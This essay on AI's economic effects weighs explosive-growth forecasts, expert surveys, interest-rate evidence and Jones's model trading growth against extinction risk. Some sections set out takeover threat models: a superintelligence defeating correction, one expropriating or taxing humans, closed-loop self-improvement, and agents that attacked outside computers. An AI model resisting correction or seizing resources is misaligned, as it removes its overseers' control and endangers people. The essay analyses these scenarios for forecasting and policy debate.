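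Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt the explosive models. Suppose every product requires five tasks, each taking an hour of work, and AI comes to do four of them without human labor. All the workers can move to the fifth task, so output can rise fivefold. It can't rise further, however capable AI becomes at the other four, because each product still takes an hour of human work. A fivefold rise is growth of about 11% a year over 15 years, or about 5.5% a year over 30. If AI did 99% of the work instead of 80%, the ceiling would be a hundredfold rise, and with full automation there would be no ceiling. The last few tasks therefore have a disproportionate effect on the forecast, which helps to explain how economists with similar models reach such different results.

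Real economies are more flexible than this example because people can substitute one good for another. But price changes also limit growth. When AI makes something nearly free, people spend less of their income on it and more on whatever remains scarce, such as land or care from another person. GDP weights goods by what people spend on them, so the sectors that improve most end up with the smallest weights.

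In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas apply this reasoning to several of the industry's forecasts. Amodei spoke of growth of 10 to 15% a year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% "and beyond", and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. They suggest first asking how much richer we expect to be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which sounds like a great deal, takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

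Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do. They still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth, they argue, needs five things to go right together:

1. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
2. People have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
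3. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value.
5. Automated research has to make technology advance explosively.

The second condition seems the hardest to avoid, because it is another form of the bottleneck argument and still applies after the technology works. The fourth is different, because cyberattacks would have to do extraordinary damage to cancel growth of 15%, and smaller ones would only reduce it. Still, the general point is sound, and the model by Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic published, supports it, since GDP growth reaches double digits only in the model's extreme scenario.

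Moll has bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a crash would not count, and the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a boom. The threshold is generous to Moll, because he would still win if growth were 12% every year, even though that would refute his essay.

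### The forecasting study by Karger and colleagues

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what experts expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 who work on AI policy at American research institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the general public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers often report the industry and policy groups together as AI experts.

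Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates their publishing contracts. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI.

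Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The median for the rapid scenario was lower, at 10%, because a few high answers pulled up the average. No group considered the rapid scenario the most likely.

Respondents then forecast the American economy, first as they expected it to develop and then assuming each scenario had come true. The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth and of the share of adults who have or are looking for a job, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

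| Group | Respondents | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Expected growth, 2045–49 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2045–49 | Adults in the labor force if progress is rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

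For the years to 2030, every group expected growth of about 2.5%, just above the current 2.4%. The economists' figure is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, which were all close to 2%. The ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. Accounts of the study give different growth figures for the rapid scenario because they cover different groups of people. The abstract in the latest listing of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), from May, gives "around 4%" for experts in general, whereas 3.5% is the median for economists alone.

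Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth is closer to the American boom of 1951 to 1973, when growth averaged about 4%, than to explosive growth. Small differences in growth add up, and by 2050 the economists' rapid scenario yields an economy 25% larger than the one they expect. But respondents gave these forecasts after being told to assume that machines would be better than humans at most tasks.

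Their written explanations mention the kinds of obstacle that Moll and Imas describe. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centers take years to build, and the population is aging. Some economists' forecasts also took account of existential risk, social collapse and war, which they said could hold growth back if AI advanced rapidly.

The employment forecasts depart further from experience. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall by about seven points, to 55%, by 2050. In the slow scenario, they expect it to fall by only 2.8 points, mostly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points to AI, though they warn that the two scenarios may differ in other ways. In a population of 270 million adults, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they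 round to 10 million jobs. Unemployment is expected to rise only to 6%, since people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71%, though they think the median household would also be better off.

These medians come with a lot of uncertainty. The typical economist's 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7% a year in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues split the total variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts. About 79% came from each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and about 5% came from uncertainty about which scenario would occur. Disagreement between forecasters about how much growth a given scenario would bring accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%.

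This contradicts a common view, which the economist Tom Cunningham had expressed as "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." A separate panel in February 2026 gave some support to Karger and colleagues. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the original respondents had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

The result is weaker than it looks from the figures 16.1 and 0.3. Two people who both assume "rapid" progress may picture very different AI systems, one just past the threshold and the other a superintelligence, and the method treats the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues concede this, though they think the effect is small because the written explanations describe similar capabilities. They also capped growth at 10% when they calculated the variance, so a forecast of 30% counted the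 same as one of 10%. This keeps a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance, but the argument over explosive growth is about those forecasts. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so respondents forecasting growth for 2050 had to imagine the next twenty years of AI for themselves.

The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, calls the participants "69 leading economists". Only two of them came from the study's category of well-known economists, and as a group the participants were younger and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region, which changed little. They suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical charts shown beside each question.

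Later surveys still show a gap with the industry's forecasts. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% of the 94 economists polled by the Financial Times in October 2026 expected significant gains from AI in many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years. "Significant" could mean half a point of growth or five, so the poll hardly tests the larger claims. The same month, the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity. That would take growth of about 8% a year from 2025, before adjusting for inflation. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) contrasted this with another Forecasting Research Institute finding, that about 80% of each group it asked expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

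Growth might also matter less to people than its size suggests. Economists in the Karger study expected Americans in 2050 to rate their lives at 6.5 out of 10 if AI advanced rapidly, slightly below today's 6.7. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that life ratings worldwide are also expected to stay about the same, despite large expected gains in health and income. These ratings hardly moved during the financial crisis or the pandemic, so they may not reflect even a benefit as large as a cure for cancer. But anyone weighing the gains against a risk of extinction, as Jones does in a model discussed below, has to decide how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich.

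### The Dallas Fed's chart of abundance and extinction

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which charts American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 under four scenarios. GDP per person grew by about 1.9% a year over the historical period, in a nearly straight line through two world wars and the Great Depression. The first scenario continues that trend, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. In the third, a benign singularity, machines learn to produce everything and GDP per person rises steeply. In the fourth, machines turn on humanity, humans go extinct and GDP falls to zero.

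Wynne and Derr called the modest line more reasonable and wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme, but they did not attach a probability to any of the lines. The chart nevertheless spread widely among investors and AI researchers, and Clark was among those who shared it. Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither singularity line came from a model or even a spreadsheet. That is true, and Wynne and Derr had labeled both lines hypothetical. But the upward curve has the shape that some growth models produce when machines do both the work and the research.

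Their remark about evidence is a stronger argument against abundance than against extinction. If a benign singularity were under way, growth would have to speed up, and it has not in 150 years of data. An approaching extinction need not show up in GDP, because the economy could do very well until shortly before the end, as in Altman's joke about great companies.

The modest line is also a problem, because Wynne and Derr based it on 0.3 points, the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that ran up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Over ten years, an extra 0.3 points a year would leave people about 3% richer, which Moneywise calculates as roughly $2,900 a person by 2050. The median would leave them about 16% richer. That is still small compared with the vertical line, but it is about five times the gain that Wynne and Derr drew.

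## Whether the two claims contradict each other

A person can consistently believe that AI may make the world far richer and that it may kill everyone. Both beliefs assume that AI will become extremely powerful, so evidence for that assumption supports both. However, the possible gains are a reason to develop AI quickly, while the risk is a reason to wait.

### The premise that both claims share

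Jones called the gains and the danger correlated. An AI system that can run laboratories, design drugs and manage factories without human help can do great good, but the same skills would let it do great harm if it pursued the wrong aims. Conversely, a system too weak to threaten anyone is probably also too weak to replace the world's scientists.

To see how this links the two claims, suppose, using invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by some date, and that very large gains and extinction can happen only if it does. If it arrives, the chances are 50% for large and lasting gains, 10% for extinction and 40% for something in between. The overall chance is then 20% for the gains (0.4 × 0.5) and 4% for extinction (0.4 × 0.1). The table shows what happens if only the chance of arrival changes.

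| Chance of transformative AI | Chance of large, lasting gains | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 40% | 8% |

Someone who moves from the top row to the bottom row becomes eight times as hopeful and eight times as afraid without learning anything about whether AI is safe.

A speaker who gave lasting gains a 70% chance and extinction a 50% chance would be contradicting themselves. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%, or to more than 40% in the example's middle row. Altman's 2015 joke avoids this contradiction only because the great companies in it come before the end of the world.

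News about AI's abilities moves the chance of extinction and the chance of large gains in the same direction. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reaction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. Yudkowsky expected the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet fit for a bomb but could soon be. If such a proof is three times as likely when transformative AI is on its way as when it is not, the 40% in the example should rise to 67%. The chance of extinction then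 rises from 4% to 6.7% and the chance of large gains from 20% to 33%, so a scientist who celebrated the proof and a pessimist who dreaded it could both be reading the evidence correctly.

News about control moves the chances of extinction and large gains in opposite directions. If researchers found a reliable way to prevent misalignment, the chance of extinction given transformative AI might fall from 10% to 2%, and the chance of large gains given transformative AI might rise by the same 8 percentage points. The overall chance of extinction would then be 0.8%, and the overall chance of large gains would be 23.2%.

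Jones wrote that the richest world "seems most likely" to be the dangerous one, a weaker claim than the rule in the example. A fairly modest system could help a terrorist make a pathogen without making anyone richer. A system that only designs drugs could save millions of lives without being able to take over anything. The more of the danger or the gains that comes from limited systems like these, the less closely the chance of large gains is tied to the chance of catastrophe.

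### Where the claims recommend opposite actions

Stopping AI development would reduce the 40%, and with it both the danger and the hoped-for gains. Alignment research would reduce the 10%, making the danger smaller and the gains more likely. A slowdown would delay the gains, which would mean lives lost (discussed in a later section), but it may also give researchers time to make AI safer. So in practice the two claims conflict about whether and when to build transformative AI, but hardly at all about whether to make it safe.

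People who focus on one claim tend to treat it as wholly incompatible with the other. Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, describes the logic of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which hesitation causes preventable suffering and death. At the other extreme, a Current Affairs article is titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. That principle is too broad, because "could" covers a chance of one in a billion as well as one in ten. At one in ten, it is hard to dispute except by arguing that somebody else would build the product anyway. Amodei accepts both claims and proposed slowing the most advanced research, but the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, still found him too timid.

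Mudd calls the visions of utopia and catastrophe "incompatible", but she describes a clash between ways of imagining the future, not between the two claims. After Hiroshima, the philosopher Günther Anders wrote of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. Mudd writes that a photograph can show a ruined city but not human extinction, whereas the builders of AI imagine cured diseases and endless abundance in rich detail. If she is right, people may accept both claims and still give the danger too little weight.

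### Accepting both claims

The Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, fully accepts both claims. He wrote that thinking the technology is free of risk would be "an act of hubris or insanity", and also that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance. He added that continued success makes the tool more likely to become independent and perhaps design its own successor. That gives a mechanism for Jones's correlation, since each step that makes a system more useful also moves it towards needing people less.

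In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks this outlook into three predictions: within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, the resulting AI will soon surpass the most capable humans at virtually every mental task, and the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. The predictions leave open whether the change will be good, so they can support either hope or fear. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatanism, because pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously.

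He also points out that each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can agree that AI will speed up AI research and still doubt that this will transform the world within a decade. The predictions also build on one another, so a person who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the one before it has come true, should give all three together only about 34%.

### The gains without the danger

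In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen dismissed the danger mainly on the grounds that AI is not alive and has no motives, so it is a category error to fear that it will decide to kill people. But a chess program beats every human player without any desire to win. The worry about misalignment requires only that a system choose actions that reliably lead to some result, and that the result be bad for people.

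In *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) relies more on the record of past warnings. He writes that pessimists spent the decade to 2023 predicting the end of jobs, then began predicting extinction when the jobs didn't disappear. By his figures, American unemployment was still only 4.5% in August 2026. In March 2026, two Anthropic economists found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and Danish data on 25,000 employees gave the same result. Messer expects "the most magical stretch of history" any generation has known.

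His history is wrong on one point, because Joy and Bostrom warned of extinction years before the first wave he describes. The employment figures are good evidence against the prediction that mass unemployment would have arrived by now, but poor evidence about extinction, because nobody expected rising unemployment to be the first sign of that risk. If the figures do suggest that AI is less powerful than people thought, they are evidence against the magical age as well as the catastrophe.

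Anyone who expects the gains but not the danger has to accept that AI will be extremely powerful and explain why people will stay in charge of it. Messer says the end of humanity is not coming "unless we decide we want it". That assumes people will still be making the decision, which is the point in dispute.

### The danger that cancels the gains

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that superintelligence would be enormously powerful but think almost none of that power would benefit people. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system scores well in training, rather than writing its aims by hand, so the aims it ends up with may match theirs only in the situations that training covered. A superintelligence with different aims would have other uses for the matter and energy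 that people need to live. Since it could defeat any attempt to correct it, its makers would have to get its aims right the first time.

In the invented example, this view raises the chance of extinction given transformative AI from 10% to perhaps 95%. The overall chance of extinction becomes 38%, and the chance of large gains is at most 2%. Rapid progress is then almost entirely bad news, which explains how a mathematical proof could alarm Yudkowsky so much. Any wealth that AI created before extinction would be temporary, and it would not matter which country had won the race.

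The high estimate of the risk of disaster is the weak point. Training can produce unintended aims, but it does not follow that nearly every superintelligence would have fatal ones. Amodei argues that models need not become single-minded, which is one reason to doubt the estimate, but the risk could still be far above zero.

### Why a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people might have reasons to keep them alive. In his model, the system needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If governments can punish theft, it buys the zinc, because that leaves it better off than stealing and being punished. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only part of the zinc, because people who lost everything would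 move to a rival's territory.

Thompson then considers a system with no rivals. It can take everything, but people who have lost everything will produce little the next year. Let S be what the system gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it could get every year by taxing people instead. It prefers to tax if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is the weight it puts on next year compared with this one. With invented values of 100, 10 and 30, the condition is 90δ ≥ 70, so the system taxes if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term aims could make it more predatory.

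Thompson's last case is a system with only one chance to take anything. People can then threaten to produce no more than they need to survive. The system cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, so it either pays in advance or ignores them. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the system and the system is short-sighted.

The model leaves out replacing people altogether, the option Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. If machines on the same land could bring in 40 a year, a patient system would have no reason to settle for 30 in taxes. Thompson answers with comparative advantage, arguing that the system has more valuable things to do than dig up zinc and so gains by leaving that work to humans. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work is worth as much as the land, food and energy they use. In Hans Moravec's scenario, trade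 goes on until humans can no longer afford to live.

Some of Thompson's reassuring outcomes would be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition. Thompson calls the superintelligence that taxes people a "rational autocrat", and accepts that it might be a rational slave-owner. People who lived under such a superintelligence forever would survive but lose control of their future.

### AI as a normal technology

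Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise behind both claims. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticizes utopian and dystopian visions alike for treating AI as something like a separate species. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world a great deal. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) put AI's effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, which makes AI transformative by Karnofsky's definition. But he doubts that the effects will arrive suddenly or that they require a superintelligence.

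Narayanan's argument is about the gap between what AI can do and what people can use it for. If an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks gets the same 70% right every time, a firm can safely hand those tasks over, but if it could fail unpredictably at any task, it needs constant supervision. His team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. He estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of the work in software, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if AI made coding and debugging instantaneous, a team would still need about two thirds of the time it needed before.

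He applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. New medical treatments often need clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and computation cannot replace those trials. Some problems, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead, are beyond any intelligence. He therefore treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which implies the others. He expects the economic transformation to take a couple of decades.

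Slow adoption is a better argument against sudden wealth than against sudden danger. A hospital has to choose, test and install an AI system before patients can benefit, but a system that escapes control can do harm without anyone adopting it. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 did not need their targets to install them. Narayanan answers that people must refuse to give AI that much freedom. He said a world in which AI systems own companies and fire people would be "already dystopian", whether or not the systems were aligned. Refusing is a sensible policy aim, but it is less reassuring as a prediction, since companies are already giving agents more freedom because it is profitable.

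Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up confusion. It presents the core of their thesis as a causal account of how AI affects society, and calls this "a very weak claim". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson illustrated the difference between AI and past technologies with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

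Narayanan has since become more open to that possibility. In July he said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He thought this would mostly help with work that a computer can check, such as making models faster, and that AI was nowhere close to the great leaps of human creativity. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later. A computer can check a proof, so the result fits his distinction, but the work a computer can check now includes some of the hardest intellectual work. Much therefore depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics, as Yudkowsky expects, and how much it relies on judgment that nobody knows how to test.

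In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that even fully automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break, because people would still do the work between the tasks. He called this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. But he also wrote that people could lose control through "full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors in a closed loop, and he proposed regulating that process directly. OpenAI had just said that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. Narayanan and some of the people he disagrees with therefore differ much more about how likely the closed loop is than about whether it would be dangerous.

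Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, takes a harder line. He says that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence, that larger language models will not be nearly enough, and that futurists have peddled the idea of self-improving AI since the 1960s. But AI now does part of the work of building AI, so the idea's age is not evidence against it. Newport's view also depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, while much of Narayanan's argument would still hold if AI could do far more than he expects.

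### Growth as a cause of the danger

In Jones's argument, the gains and the danger have a common cause. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that pursuing the gains is itself a cause of the danger. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits and stop treating GDP growth as a goal. Companies that compete for profit have reasons to move fast and neglect safety. O'Neill and colleagues also write that if people develop advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth, they will be training it to pursue endless growth too, possibly at humanity's expense.

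They also doubt the value of the gains, because extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have what they need, and explosive growth could wreck the environment even if AI made production cleaner. A factory that becomes more efficient usually produces more, which uses up much of the saving. Their proposals include capping resource use, treating AI as a commons, preferring AI tools to agents that act by themselves, and having systems aim for "enough" of something instead of as much as possible.

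The point about competition is convincing, and Joy and Amodei make it too, without wanting to end growth. The claim that an economy's goal becomes the AI's goal is weaker, because a profit-seeking company can train a model to be cautious, and a public body could train one badly. Even a system told to make only a thousand paperclips might seize more resources to be certain it had made them. Countries also race for military reasons, which would remain even if their citizens stopped caring about GDP. Still, the argument identifies a flaw in the invented numbers, where the 10% chance of extinction is a fixed fact about the technology, when it partly depends on why people are building it and how much of a hurry they are in.

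### What interest rates reveal about both expectations

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 essay that if investors expected AI to bring either great wealth or extinction, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should already be high. They developed the argument into a paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 15 years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean much less to her then than it does now. She would rather borrow against her future wealth and spend more today. If many people think this way, people borrow more and save less, and the real interest rate rises. Someone who expects to be dead in 15 years also has little reason to save, so fear of extinction raises the rate too.

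A standard formula combines the two effects: r = ρ + γg + m. The real interest rate is r, ordinary impatience is ρ, the expected growth of consumption is g, and the yearly chance of extinction is m. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, again for illustration, then the real rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction. The rate rises to 11% if they expect 10% growth and no risk of extinction, or 2% growth and an 8% yearly chance of extinction. A rate of 11% would therefore be strong evidence that investors expected either very fast growth or a high risk of extinction, but it would not help us tell which.

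Actual rates were low when Chow and colleagues examined 30- to 50-year real rates in January 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The first reading would reduce the 40% in the invented example, so low rates are evidence against both the hope and the fear. The gap between Silicon Valley's forecasts and the bond market remained in March 2026, when Basil Halperin discussed the reasons for it in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

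Low rates would be stronger evidence if investors could easily profit from correcting them. An investor who is sure that AI will arrive soon can bet on higher rates, but she may be dead when the bet pays off, or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. People who fear extinction may also keep saving in case they survive. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods worth saving for, such as a treatment that slows aging, an extra dollar could be worth more in a rich future than it is today.

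Later work has disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Caleb Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that whoever is wealthy when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labor. People then compete to pile up wealth beforehand, and in his main scenarios one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Nothing like that has happened. By Messer's figures, the Federal Reserve's main rate in June 2026 was 3.5% to 3.75%, while prices had risen 3.8% in the year to April, so the real short-term rate was roughly zero. (The central bank sets that rate, so it is a less direct guide to investors' beliefs than long-term bonds.)

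*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the bond investment firm PIMCO, argues that AI could push rates down over the next several years. People worried about their jobs or investments may save more and want safer assets, and governments may look like safer borrowers if AI is expected to improve their finances. Rates could then be low even while many people believe that AI will change a great deal.

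The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi took a more direct approach in a September 2025 working paper, examining American bond yields around major releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the standard theory, this meant that investors had come to expect slower growth, worry less about extinction, or see a world without scarcity as less likely, but the yields alone cannot show which of these happened.

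## A model of how much extinction risk growth is worth

Jones built two models to work out how much risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for growth, first in his 2023 working paper and then in the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Bond yields cannot show this. Depending on the models' inputs, the best choice is to accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies, a 4% chance, or no chance at all.

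### Growth in exchange for a yearly risk

In the simpler model, a society can switch on an advanced AI and later switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a chance d each year that everyone dies. The society chooses only how many years (T) to run the AI. After T years, consumption per person has risen by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that the society has survived is e^(−dT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever, and that death has a value of zero.

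Running the AI for one more year makes everyone richer by g but adds a risk d of losing all future life. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones measures in years of consumption and calls v. If v is 6, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as d × v is less than g, so society should stop when v reaches g/d. Population size and the weight people give to the future don't affect this result because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

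Today's value of 6 is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 more years to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times a year's consumption, which he rounds to 6.

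If g is 10% and d is 1%, then in the first year the growth is worth 10% of consumption and the risk is equivalent to losing 6% (1% × 6), so society should switch the AI on. If d is 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should never switch it on. The break-even risk is 1.67% a year.

A society that does start becomes richer, and its people value their lives more, until v reaches 10, when the society should stop. How long that takes depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's.

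- With γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, v = 6 + ln c. For v to reach 10, ln c must reach 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise in consumption of 57%. It takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is about 4%.

With γ = 3, society would stop after 2.4 years, having become 27% richer at a risk of about 2%. Jones told SIEPR that the one-in-three result surprised him. A summary of a lecture he gave in a Princeton series (Markus' Academy, 2023) compares the 55-fold gain to all the growth of the past 2,000 years.

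### How fast money loses its value

The results differ so much because γ determines whether there is a ceiling on how good life can get. With γ = 2, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich and 6.9 for someone ten times as rich, and it never reaches 7. Even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth. Economists call utility with such a ceiling bounded, and in Jones's formula it is bounded whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, however rich people are.

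Studies give conflicting evidence about the value of γ. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) prefer 1.5 and write that most estimates from individual behavior are above 1. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead looked at how the value of a statistical life changes with income. The studies he cites suggest that people who are 10% richer value their lives 5 to 10% more. In Jones's model with γ = 2, they would value their lives about 22% more. Lashkari's figures imply a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, lower than any value Jones used.

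If γ is as low as 0.5, v falls as people get richer, so it never reaches 10. In the model, a longer run is then always better than a shorter one, even though a 1% yearly risk makes eventual extinction certain. Few people would accept that conclusion. The studies may not apply to people far richer than anyone they covered, or the formula may be wrong for gambles of this kind.

Growiec and Prettner are suspicious of the formula. In their model, as in Jones's, the number that describes how willing people are to move spending from one year to another also determines how willing humanity is to risk extinction. They see no obvious reason why one number should describe both, and call the subject "uncharted territory". So even a careful estimate of γ from people's savings could be the wrong number to use for extinction risk.

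### A single gamble, with or without longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. The model is used to calculate the cutoff, the highest risk worth taking, and does not require a guess about the yearly risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, in a singularity. Jones also considers an AI that halves mortality, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

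| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with a singularity | Cutoff with 10% growth and half the mortality | Cutoff with a singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A short calculation explains the 7.1%. With γ = 2, well-being after a singularity is 7 every year. Without AI, it starts at 6 and rises slowly as the economy grows, for an average of 6.5 when later years are given less weight. A gamble with extinction risk x is worth (1 − x) × 7, which equals 6.5 when x is 1/14, or 7.1%. With 10% growth, well-being gets close to 7 within a few decades, so the cutoff is not much lower. Jones told SIEPR that such growth "would be just as good as a singularity".

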